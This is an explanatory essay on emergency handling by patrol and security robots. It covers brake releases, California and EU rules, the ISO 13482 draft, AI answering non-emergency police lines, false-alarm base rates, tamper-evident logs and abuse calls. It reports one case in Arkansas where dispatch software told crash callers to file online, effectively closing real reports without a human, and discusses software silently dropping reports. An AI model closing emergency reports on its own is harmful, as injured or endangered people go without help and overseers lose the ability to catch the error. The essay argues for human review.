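Whether people at the scene can move a stopped robot out of the way depends on its brakes. A K5 with free wheels needs a push of about 40 newtons on level ground, which a child could manage. With the wheels locked on dry concrete it needs about 1,100 newtons, roughly the force needed to lift 110 kg and too much for one person. A brake release is therefore as important as the stop. On a slope of 1 in 12, however, a person who releases the brakes has to hold back about 155 newtons, so the release should work only while someone squeezes a handle. ISO's 2024 draft has a clause on moving a robot in emergencies and another on preventing unauthorised use, and these aims conflict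 here because an easy release would also help a thief. Alerting the operator whenever someone uses the handle is probably the best compromise.

California has addressed this problem in more detail for driverless cars. Its motor vehicle department has long required companies to give police and fire services a plan that explains how to contact a remote operator, tell whether a car is driving itself and get it off the road. Assembly Bill 1777, a 2024 state law, added duties that took effect in July 2026. Companies must staff a dedicated phone line for emergency officials and fit each car with a two-way voice link, so that an officer at the car can reach a person with the authority to halt it or have it moved. Officials can also send a message closing an area to a company's cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The long wait on Waymo's hotline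 during the blackout came about half a year before these duties began.

European law sets out what the supervisor may do to the machine but doesn't give outsiders a way to reach the supervisor. California's law gives officials a way to reach the operator, but not other outsiders, such as a wheelchair user stuck behind a car. It also doesn't apply to robots on pavements or in buildings.

Security robot clients could copy most of it cheaply. A fire crew needs a phone number on the robot that reaches a person, a way to push the robot aside, and one command that clears a whole building of robots. If a site's robots all drive to their marked spots when the fire alarm goes off, the crew may never need to call. The two-minute limit seems generous for a shopping centre, where an operator can reach its few robots with a single command.

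### Robots that ask for help

Most robots sometimes need human help. A K5 security robot can't open a door, and a wheeled delivery robot can't free itself from deep snow. A robot that needs help can ask someone nearby or a remote operator, who may be busy with requests from the public.

Manuela Veloso's group at Carnegie Mellon University designed its CoBot robots to ask people for help. The robots had no arms, so they asked people to press lift buttons and move chairs out of the way, and they covered more than 1,000 km inside university buildings. Stephanie Rosenthal, who worked on the project, also studied which office workers a robot should approach, considering who was likely to be in and who shouldn't be interrupted again. In Munich, the Autonomous City Explorer robot travelled about 1.5 km to the central square without a map or satellite positioning by asking passers-by for directions.

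The robots in both projects got help by asking people for it, but some conditions were favourable. The Carnegie Mellon staff knew the robots and saw them every day. In Munich, a research robot on the street was a novelty, and giving it directions took a few seconds.

People sometimes help commercial robots without being asked. In *With a Little Help of Humans*, Anna Dobrosovestnova and colleagues (2022) studied delivery robots stuck in the snow in Tallinn, Estonia, where passers-by pushed them free. The company saves an employee's trip because a stranger does the work for nothing. It is fair to ask for a push, but less fair to build a service that depends on strangers' unpaid help every winter.

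The success rates in the Harvard dormitory experiment suggest roughly how long a robot might wait for help. If someone walked past every two minutes, the plain robot would wait almost 11 minutes on average, and the one posing as a food delivery robot less than three. For the plain robot, calling an operator would usually be faster.

That experiment was designed as a warning about security, because the robot had no legitimate reason to be in the building. People who are regularly asked to hold doors for robots may get used to doing it, even for a robot sent by a burglar. The operator should handle doors, gates and alarms, because the operator can check who is asking.

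For other requests, a few limits seem reasonable:

- Ask for things that take a few seconds and that the person can undo, such as pressing a lift button.
- Never ask anyone to lift, push or pull a machine as heavy as a K5, and never ask anyone to step into traffic.
- Ask once, accept silence as a refusal, and then call the operator.
- Withdraw the request as soon as anyone presses the help button or the stop.

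The second limit does not apply when the robot is blocking an exit and people must move it to get out. The operator should then give the instructions and release the brakes.

### The rules as they stand

No single standard covers a patrol robot in a public place. According to The Robot Report, the Association for Advancing Automation announced the revised ISO 10218 in 2025, but that standard covers industrial robots. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, an early working draft of another standard, defines an industrial environment as a workplace where the public is excluded or has restricted access, so a shopping centre would not count as one.

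The relevant standard is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014 and covers personal care robots. Its revision widens the subject to service robots in general, including professional ones. In June 2026 ISO still listed the revision as a final draft awaiting approval, so the 2014 edition was the current one. The 2024 draft has clauses on stopping functions, braking, restarting, and controls that command several robots at once. Its scope leaves out several robots that the public meets:

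- "military or public force application robots"
- cleaning robots that fall under three separate electrical standards
- anything faster than 20 km/h

The draft also sets no requirements for taking part in road traffic, so it doesn't deal with a delivery robot at a crossing.

The standard's exclusion for public forces depends on the application, so a K5 patrolling a shopping centre would fall under the standard, while the same model leased to a police department might not. The European exclusion is narrower, covering machinery "specially designed and constructed for military or police purposes". The K5 is a general security robot that hotels and casinos also lease, so a police force that puts its own lettering on one probably hasn't taken it outside the law, though a robot built to order for the police would be.

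The exclusion is still in the current text, and the supervisory function is unchanged. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the machinery law in July 2026, but it changed only three articles, on future safety requirements, standards and the Commission's powers, according to *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*. The law applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a directive from 2006.

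Under the Omnibus, the Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the machinery law by 2 August 2028. These would apply to AI that serves a safety function, which might include software that recognises pedestrians. The British government expects relatively few machines to meet the threshold at present, according to the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) for Northern Ireland.

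The supervisory function lets a remote operator only stop the robot, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. An operator who steered the robot around a car park to follow a suspect would be acting as a driver, and the rules for remote-controlled machines would apply, including the requirement to stop when the validation signal fails. The law also requires an autonomous machine's control system to carry out its safety functions by itself even when a supervisor gives orders, so a remote operator can't make the robot drive into someone its sensors have detected.

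A patrol robot whose only dangerous movement is driving may be able to comply with the law without a stop button that a passer-by can reach. The law requires machines to have an emergency stop, with exceptions such as where it wouldn't reduce the risk. But under a later clause, the section containing that requirement "does not apply to the travelling function" of mobile machines. For driving, the law instead requires brakes, a main device with which a driver can stop the machine and, where safety demands it, an independent emergency device. It also requires autonomous machines to work in a fenced zone, to detect people and obstacles, or both. Makers may still fit a stop button because their risk assessment calls for it.

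The EU law also leaves a gap for delivery robots. According to its preamble, it covers road vehicles that have no approval rules of their own, except for the risks of driving on public roads. Those risks fall under national traffic law, which varies by country.

The same law requires some machines to have "a means of summoning help", but only where a person could get trapped inside and the maker can't prevent it. It also requires software-based safety systems with self-evolving behaviour to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for one year, solely so that the maker can prove compliance if a national authority asks. After an accident like the one in 2016, an inspector could request those records, but the child's parents would have no right to them under this law and might again have only the maker's account.

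In the United States, these documents bind a robot's maker only if a contract or law adopts them. A city that leases patrol robots can use the lease to require what they omit: a stop button within public reach, brakes that engage without power, a release that a fire crew can use, and access to the logs after any injury.

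## Reports the robot must not handle itself

Speech software that can answer the public is already on sale for much less than the cost of a guard to answer the phone all night, so clients will be tempted to let it answer their robots' help lines. This is harmless when a driver asks about opening hours, but riskier with a report, meaning a help request in which someone tells the robot about a crime, an injury, a fire or a threat. If someone reports a stabbing and the software replies with the garage's closing time, an emergency stop doesn't help, because it halts the robot's motors.

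### Five steps from report to response

Handling a report can involve five steps:

1. Pass on: carry the report to a human, with the place, the sound and the video.
2. Sort by urgency: put the report ahead of or behind others, or choose which desk gets it.
3. Advise: tell the person what to do, such as leaving the building or pressing on a wound.
4. Decide: settle whether the report is true and whether anyone should come.
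5. Act: do something on the spot, such as sounding an alarm, unlocking a first-aid kit or blocking someone's way.

The table proposes what a robot may do alone at each step.

| Step | Crime | Injury | Fire | Threat |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pass on | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, silently if the attacker may be near |
| Sort by urgency | Up only | Up only | Up only | Up only |
| Advise | "Move somewhere safe" | Fixed first-aid text until a human answers | The building's evacuation message | No |
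| Decide | No | No | No | No |
| Act | Stay and keep recording | Stay, light the spot, unlock a first-aid kit | Clear the exits and play the message | Alert the operator silently |

The robot can safely pass the report to a human in all four cases. The report may be a joke, but the human can usually find that out in well under a minute.

Software can also safely move a report up the queue. If it reacts to the word "breathing" and the caller only wanted to complain about the garage's air, an operator has lost a few seconds. Moving a report down could leave an injured person waiting behind complaints about parking fees. (Moving one report up does push the others back. The time limits in the routing rule still apply to those, so a low rank can't hold a report forever.)

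The robot's advice is safest when the ambulance service or the building's fire officer has written it in advance. If someone reports a threat, even a prewritten message is risky, because the right advice depends on where the attacker is and whether he can hear the message.

### What software already does with phone calls

No company appears to have published a trial of software that handles reports made through a patrol robot. The closest evidence comes from American emergency centres, several of which put AI on their non-emergency lines in 2025 and 2026.

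San Diego County's sheriff started such a system in March 2026. It asks the caller questions, then answers, transfers the call or puts the caller in a queue for a dispatcher (Police1, *How San Diego County uses AI to answer non-emergency calls*). Norfolk, Virginia, has a similar system that draws its answers only from documents the city has approved (WTKR, *Norfolk uses artificial intelligence to handle thousands of non-emergency calls*). The table adds figures from Police1's *How AI is helping a Nevada police department reduce non-emergency dispatch calls* and Taylor's *AI cut Arkansas dispatchers' call load by 56%*.

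| Place | Non-emergency calls the AI finishes alone | What brings in a dispatcher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Craighead County, Arkansas | 56% over 30 days | Words such as "emergency", "breathing" or "fire" |
| Norfolk, Virginia | Over 40% | The caller asks for a person, or needs police or a fire crew |
| Sparks, Nevada | 25% in the first two weeks | A call that may be life-threatening |
| San Diego County, California | Up to 20% | An emergency, a call the AI can't place, or a caller who asks |

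The percentages measure how much work the software took off dispatchers, but not how often it was right. When Craighead County first used its system, the software told some callers who reported car crashes to file a report online. The county sends an officer to every crash, a dispatcher told the local station K8 News. Each of those calls would count as one the AI finished without a dispatcher. Taylor doesn't say how many callers there were or whether anyone was hurt.

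In effect, the software's advice to those callers also determined that no officer would come. This is a likely failure for a robot too, because polite advice can close a report without anyone noticing.

The Arkansas system's trigger words help move calls up, but a caller who says "my husband has collapsed" uses none of the three that Taylor lists. San Diego's communications coordinator told Figueroa (2026), in *Calif. sheriff's department to answer non-emergency calls with AI*, that the software there analyzes the whole statement instead of checking for keywords. This approach should miss fewer emergencies, though the sheriff's office hasn't published an error rate.

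New Orleans lets software answer a 911 call only when every call-taker is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash that somebody has already reported, according to the 911 agency's director, Fasold, in *OPCD responds to article on use of AI*. In August 2026 a newspaper reported in a headline that AI would answer the city's 911 calls instead of a human. The agency denied this, and the newspaper corrected its story, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

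The software asks the caller whether the call is about the same crash. If the caller gives any answer except yes, the software returns them to the queue for a human, according to the agency's statement in The Blaze's *New Orleans 911 shoots down report that it is replacing humans* (2026). If the caller says yes, the software explains that the crash is already known and asks them to stay on the line if they were involved or have more information.

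IBTimes UK's *New Orleans Confirms AI Is Now Answering Certain 911 Calls* reports that the software handles 15 to 18 of every 20 calls about one crash. The agency told reporters that it had audited every call in the trial and that 100% were "processed properly", but it didn't define "properly". Two professors at Tulane University pointed out that callers aren't explicitly told they are talking to an AI.

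Evidence on software that judges medical urgency is thinner still. El Comercio's *Nueva Orleans es la primera gran ciudad de EE. UU* reports that Seattle began using a tool in 2024 to help dispatchers determine which medical calls need a rapid response. Citing a Seattle Times investigation, it adds that the tool ran for more than two years without the public being told. The article gives no accuracy figures for the tool, so it isn't evidence for or against letting a robot judge how badly someone is hurt.

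### The case for a limit

Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University, told 404 Media that AI can't handle the ambiguous situations guards and police face every day. She said such systems do well in narrow circumstances but can do "miserably" outside their training data. She was speaking generally and didn't cite a test. Newer language software handles far more varied speech than older systems did, so her argument may weaken.

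However, some ambiguity comes from missing facts, which better software can't supply. A man may tell the robot that his friend is "just tired" when the friend has taken an overdose, but a guard can walk over and check.

The second argument is that some errors do far more harm than others. Suppose that wrongly closing a real emergency is 10,000 times as bad as spending three minutes of an operator's time on a false report. Software should then close a report only if the chance of a real emergency is below about 1 in 10,000. Three minutes of a guard's time in Salem costs about $1.80, so under this ratio a missed emergency is equivalent to a loss of only $18,000. A higher value would make the threshold stricter.

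Proving that software meets that threshold would take a lot of data. By a statistical rule of thumb, *n* trials without a mistake show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, so showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes 30,000 closed reports without a mistake, each followed up by a human. At ten requests a day, one robot would need eight years. A maker whose fleet receives 1,200 requests a day could do it in under a month, so the limit could one day be loosened for a fleet with good records. New Orleans' 100% is hard to interpret without the number of calls. If the trial covered 300, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

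In Hangzhou, China, wheeled traffic robots warn riders without helmets but have no power of arrest, according to *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CP24. Popa (2026), in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*, also reports that enforcement stays with human officers. A private client is even more restricted, since a robot that corners a suspected thief could expose its owner to a claim for false imprisonment.

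It is also harder to hold anyone accountable when software closes a report. A guard who hung up on someone reporting a stabbing can explain what he heard and can lose his job, but if software hung up, no individual could be asked to explain, and the companies could blame each other, as they can over a button that doesn't work. Staff may also come to defer to the software. In San Diego, some dispatchers worried that they would need the AI's permission to send a deputy, and the captain in charge conceded that he should have explained the system to them better.

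People in the security trade argue that de-escalation needs a human. Sheila Sparks, whose family runs a guard company in Ohio, told 404 Media that a human touch is essential in tense situations. She competes with robots for contracts, so she isn't neutral, but an incident in Tempe, Arizona, supports her point. A Daxbot demanded that a visitor named Adam Pioth leave, and he outwitted it in a video that reached *America's Funniest Home Videos*. Pioth didn't want to hurt anyone, but someone drunk and angry might have reacted worse to the order.

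### The case against a limit

Opponents of a limit on what the robot may handle itself would let it take over when nobody answers. At 3 a.m., with the guard on patrol and the monitoring centre busy, a robot that must wait for a human does nothing useful for someone who is bleeding.

Even when no human is reachable, closing the report would not help the bleeding person. Software closes reports to save human time, and that benefit disappears if nobody is available to read them. The robot can't send an ambulance without reaching a human dispatcher, but it can keep calling, give its location and offer first-aid instructions. The objection is strongest on advice, because someone alone with a person who has stopped breathing is better off with a recorded guide to chest compressions than with a ringing tone. The limit should therefore allow approved first-aid text, as the table does, while the robot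 keeps calling.

The second objection is that dispatchers are overloaded. In Sparks, 71% of the 160,000 calls in 2025 were not emergencies. According to WVTF's *Calling Norfolk police for something that's not an emergency?* (2026), Norfolk's police chief told the city council in August 2026 that 16 of the emergency centre's 83 posts were empty. Software can also handle surges in calls that are too large for any staff. The company behind the system in Lake County, Indiana, told CBS News that the system had handled up to 300 calls at once in training.

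The best evidence that callers benefit comes from San Diego, but it is weak. About a week after the launch, callers to the non-emergency line who went through to a dispatcher waited 128 seconds on average, compared with 211 seconds on the same day a year earlier. The comparison covers only two days, and staffing may have differed between them. The sheriff's office later reported that waits had halved, but it was still collecting data.

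Software reduces operators' work mostly by answering questions, not by handling reports, and most of that reduction remains if a person still closes every request. The fleet of 100 robots in the staffing example generates 50 requests an hour, each taking three minutes. If software answers half of them and an operator spends ten seconds reading each of those transcripts before closing the request, the work falls from 150 minutes an hour to about 79. The human check takes only about four of those minutes, and it would catch a real report that the software had misclassified as a question. Lake County does something similar, according to CBS News' *Indiana 911 call center turns to AI to take non-emergency calls*, since a staff member still checks the software's work.

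Language barriers are a good reason to have the software translate reports, but translating is part of passing a report on and doesn't require the software to decide anything. The Sparks system understands more than 30 languages, which no night guard does. Norfolk launched in English only because its 911 manager, Steven Summerlin, didn't want residents to have a long conversation with the software in another language and then reach an employee who couldn't continue it without an interpreter. The software can avoid that problem by staying on the line to interpret after a person answers. The operator should still hear the original voice, because a bad translation can sound calm when the speaker isn't.

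Police are similarly divided. Ramos, in *Governing AI in emergency communications*, describes panels of police and residents who met in May 2025 to discuss AI in dispatch. They worried about system failures and misread information, but many concluded that the benefits of careful use would outweigh the risks.

### A decision rule

The arguments suggest that software should act alone only if a mistake would cause no more than a few minutes' delay or some embarrassment, and would leave a human able to do everything they could have done before.

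Opening a line to an operator easily passes the test, because a joke report would waste only half a minute of the operator's time. Translating, moving a report up the queue and sending the location pass too. Unlocking a defibrillator also passes, although someone might steal it.

In most buildings, a robot can play an evacuation message in response to a report of fire without waiting for a human, with some reservations. A false evacuation empties shops, can cause falls on stairs, and is dangerous for hospital patients. But anyone can already set off a manual fire alarm, and most buildings accept the false alarms that result. The robot should follow the building's fire plan. If a manual alarm there triggers evacuation at once, a report of fire to the robot can do the same. If staff have a few minutes to check first, the robot should alert them and wait until that time runs out before playing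 the message. In an armed attack, a human must decide whether to play the message, because an evacuation could send people towards the attacker.

The robot must not end a call itself, because the person may have walked away by the time anyone finds the mistake. For the same reason, it must not tell someone that no ambulance is needed. It also must not follow, block or accuse a suspect, because an apology can't undo the harm if that frightens a crowd or starts a fight.

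The New Orleans system nearly passes, because the caller chooses whether to hang up. The risk is that a caller confirms they are calling about the crash and hangs up without realising that the call-taker doesn't know about a second victim. A fleet of robots could use the same design after a human has confirmed an incident, such as when a fire alarm prompts people to press ten buttons in one shopping centre. The software should then ask a question that brings out new facts, such as "Is anyone trapped or hurt?"

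### Alerts from the robot's own cameras

Many patrol robots also raise alerts unprompted. Dubai's police showed their upgraded DPR2 patrol car at a summit in November 2026. It drives itself and uses cameras to look for wanted faces, number plates, people carrying blades, street fights and thefts. An officer told Ali (2026), in *Dubai Police robot patrol can identify wanted people and vehicles*, that when the car detects a suspected crime, it alerts the police Operations Room and officers take over. The officer gave no figures for how often the alerts are right.

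A bus terminal in Kuala Lumpur began a public trial of a guard robot on 19 June 2026. The robot looks for unattended bags, smokers, blocked paths and people lying on the ground, and alerts a controller, who assesses the scene and sends the nearest guard. The controller can also speak through the robot or send it to an exit, where it plays evacuation instructions. The Straits Times' *Robot security guard reports for duty at KL’s bus terminal* adds that the robot can carry a small fire extinguisher, a first-aid kit and a defibrillator. All of this comes from the chairman of the company that supplies the guards, so it is better evidence of how the system is meant to work than of how well it works.

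Shenzhen's robot police post, in the city's Bantian area, is harder to judge because it is unclear what the robots may do before an officer looks. Its humanoids, wheeled robots, robot dogs, drones and patrol vehicles can detect suspicious behaviour, "receive emergency alerts and respond to emergencies", according to a social media post in NDTV Profit's *Robots Join China's Police Force As Autonomous Machines Take On Street Patrols* (2026). NDTV Profit also reports that, according to the authorities, the robots assist officers and don't replace them. Fraza, a Ukrainian news site, found no sign that the robots may detain anyone or use force, and treats their exact legal limits as an open question. The local government has also said that a traffic robot in Bantian may later take on alcohol checkpoints, first response at accidents and evidence collection, according to Xinhua's *Robotic traffic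 police commander debuts in south China's Shenzhen* (2026).

In Dubai and Kuala Lumpur, a person checks each alert before any response. This matters because most alerts can be false even when the software is accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in every 10,000 short video clips shows a real fight, and that the software detects 95% of fights and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the other clips. In 10,000 clips it raises, on average, 0.95 real alerts and 10 false ones, so only about 9 alerts in 100 are real.

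In general, if a share *p* of clips show a fight, the software detects a share *d* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the rest, then the share of alerts that are real is

*p·d* / (*p·d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

The next table keeps detection at 95%.

| Clips that show a fight | Real alerts, 0.1% false alarms | Real alerts, 0.01% false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 49% |
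| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9% | 9% |

Even if a robot detected every fight, 10 false alarms for each real fight would mean that only 9% of its alerts were real. A client should ask the maker for the rate of false alarms and the number of alerts a night at a similar site. Accuracy claims can mislead. The maker of the Hangzhou robots claims over 95% accuracy in recognising violations and says the robots have issued more than 170,000 warnings, but neither figure measures how many riders were warned by mistake, and Reuters couldn't verify them. A mistaken warning about a helmet does the rider little harm, so that use still meets the rule.

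If 9% of fight alerts are real, a robot that confronted people by itself would accuse about ten innocent groups for every real fight. The same alerts work well with an operator, who would find a real fight for about every six minutes of work if each alert took 30 seconds to check. An officer also confirms or dismisses each alert from the Carnegie Mellon students' patrol robot. Their *System Summary* gives people playing frisbee as its example of a false alarm.

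Camera alerts should not dial 911 automatically. Police1's *When AI sees a crisis but cannot call 911* lists the obstacles for a chatbot that detects a crisis: it often has no reliable address, its call may reach the wrong centre, nobody can call it back, and a mistake could bring police to someone's door. A patrol robot can solve the first three because it is at the scene with a map and its own phone line, but it can still make mistakes. An automatic message about a man with a knife could bring armed officers to a chef carrying his knives home from work.

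A person lying still warrants an exception. If the operator doesn't answer, the robot can ask aloud whether the person needs help and treat silence as a help request. The worst outcome is usually waking someone who is asleep.

The robot also shouldn't close a person's report because its cameras show nothing. Suppose that half of all callers who report a fight are right, and that the software detects no fight in the clip from that spot. With the invented figures above, about 1 in 21 of those reports would still be real, and closing them would leave people without help. The share would be higher if the fight was behind a pillar.

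### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act treats software as high-risk if it is meant to evaluate and classify emergency calls or to set priorities for sending police, fire crews and ambulances. That would probably include software that ranked a robot's calls to 112. It is less clear whether a button press that only reaches a shopping centre's guard desk counts as an emergency call. Software that does a narrow procedural task may fall outside the high-risk rules, so a robot that only opens a line is probably exempt.

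Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, stay aware that they may trust its output too readily, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The Act also bans most live face recognition by police in public places, so a European city couldn't simply copy the Dubai patrol.

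These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, which include emergency calls, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other safety laws.

Article 14 is weaker than the limit proposed here because it requires that a human be able to step in, but not that one approve each result. A company could let software close hundreds of reports a night while one supervisor watched a dashboard, and argue that it complied. A client that wants a person to close every report has to put that in the contract.

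### Building the limit in

A written policy that staff will review every report can fail the first night they are busy. The policy is more reliable if the software cannot bypass their review.

**Software must not close or refuse a report without a human.** The simplest way to enforce this is to control permissions on the server that holds the reports. The robot and its speech software can create a report, add to it and raise its priority, but only a named operator who has logged in can close it. The developers then have to find every indirect way a report can disappear, such as a time limit that deletes old requests, a full queue that drops new calls, a filter for prank callers, or speech software that gives up after three sentences it can't understand. Each of these should leave an open report for a human.

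The operator's screen should also prevent anyone from closing a report they haven't opened. If it has a button that closes all waiting reports, somebody will use it at the end of a shift to close reports nobody has checked.

**The robot opens the line before it asks any questions.** Some systems ask first. Gaul reports in *Residents weigh benefits and concerns of AI assistant for non-emergency calls* that the assistant on the sheriff's non-emergency line in Ozaukee County, Wisconsin, told a reporter it would transfer him to a dispatcher "as soon as I know what you're calling about". On a help button, that order wastes time. If the questions take 20 seconds and the desk takes another 20 to answer, the caller waits 40 seconds for a person. If the robot asks while the phone rings, the caller waits 20, and the guard sees the answers as text when picking up.

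**Changes to the record should be detectable.** Each entry should include a fingerprint of the previous entry, which is a short code calculated from its text that changes if anyone alters a single character. The codes below are invented.

```
41  02:14:07  button pressed, level 2, bay 214   previous 9c1e   own 47ab
42  02:14:29  operator 7 answered                previous 47ab   own d203
43  02:16:50  operator 7 closed: "false alarm"   previous d203   own 5e90
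```

If someone later changes the time in entry 41, its code no longer matches the one stored in entry 42. A company that holds the whole record could still recalculate every code from entry 41 on, so the system should send the latest code to an outsider each day, such as the client's insurer. Staff correct a mistake by adding a new entry. The record can hold a fingerprint of each video instead of the video, so the company can delete footage on schedule without breaking the chain of codes.

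The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically and requires the organisations that use them to keep those logs for at least six months. It doesn't prescribe anything like this chain.

Before launch, a tester should try to make the system lose a report. The tester can press the button and walk away, say "never mind", speak a language the software doesn't know, and disconnect the network mid-sentence. After each attempt, a human should find an open report. San Diego's testing is a good model for the speech software. Staff spent six months trying to confuse it, then let it take real calls for five minutes at a time, then ten, and eventually a few hours, while people who could step in watched.

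### Reports about the operator's own staff

When the guard desk takes the calls, a report that a guard has hit someone may reach that same guard. This follows the rule that a human must receive the report, but it has gone to the wrong person.

If a report accuses someone, their employer's staff should not be able to close it alone. The software can listen for phrases such as "your guard" or "the security man" and send a copy of the report to someone outside the company. The client could name one of its own managers to receive the copy, and a police force could name an independent complaints body. If the software flags a report by mistake, such as one about a guard who collapsed, the outsider reads a report they didn't need to see, so this step passes the decision rule.

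The robot must send the report to the outsider as well as the nearest guard, because the guard may be the only person who can reach somebody who is bleeding, and the outsider may be asleep. If the caller is in danger from the guard, the robot should offer to call 911 directly. This offer should also be on the sign, because many people won't trust a machine with the guard company's name on it to report that company.

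The company also holds the footage, so when someone reports a staff member, the system should lock the video from the minutes before and after the report and immediately send a copy or a cryptographic hash of it outside the company.

### Abuse reported beside the abuser

Some people call the police while their abuser is listening and pretend to order a pizza. Both El Comercio and TechSpot's *A misleading headline made people think AI was replacing 911 dispatchers* (2026) quote people online who asked what AI would do with such a call, including one who said he had been a 911 operator for 11 years. Neither article cites a test of AI on these calls. Software may well recognise the famous pizza story, but a new excuse will be harder to detect.

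A woman might press the robot's help button in front of her partner, lose her nerve when the guard answers, and ask where the toilets are. Software that sorts requests by topic would treat this as a routine question and give her directions. An operator watching the video may notice that her partner is gripping her arm, but should still ask only questions she can safely answer with yes or no, such as "Are you able to talk freely?"

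Software can still help in the background. Norfolk uses AI to transcribe 911 calls while a human talks to the caller, and Summerlin says this is especially useful when callers whisper. In Britain, people who call 999 from a mobile phone and can't speak can press 55 to show that the call is real. A second press on a robot's button could mean the same, though people would have to know about it, and an abuser could also read any sign explaining it.

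The robot's announcements and screen messages can alert an abuser that his victim has called for help, as they can alert any attacker nearby. If the line drops, an automatic call-back could ring after she has told him that she pressed the button by accident. When an operator suspects abuse, one command should therefore turn off the lights, messages and call-back but keep the report open. The operator can then send someone who has another reason to be there, such as a guard on a regular round.
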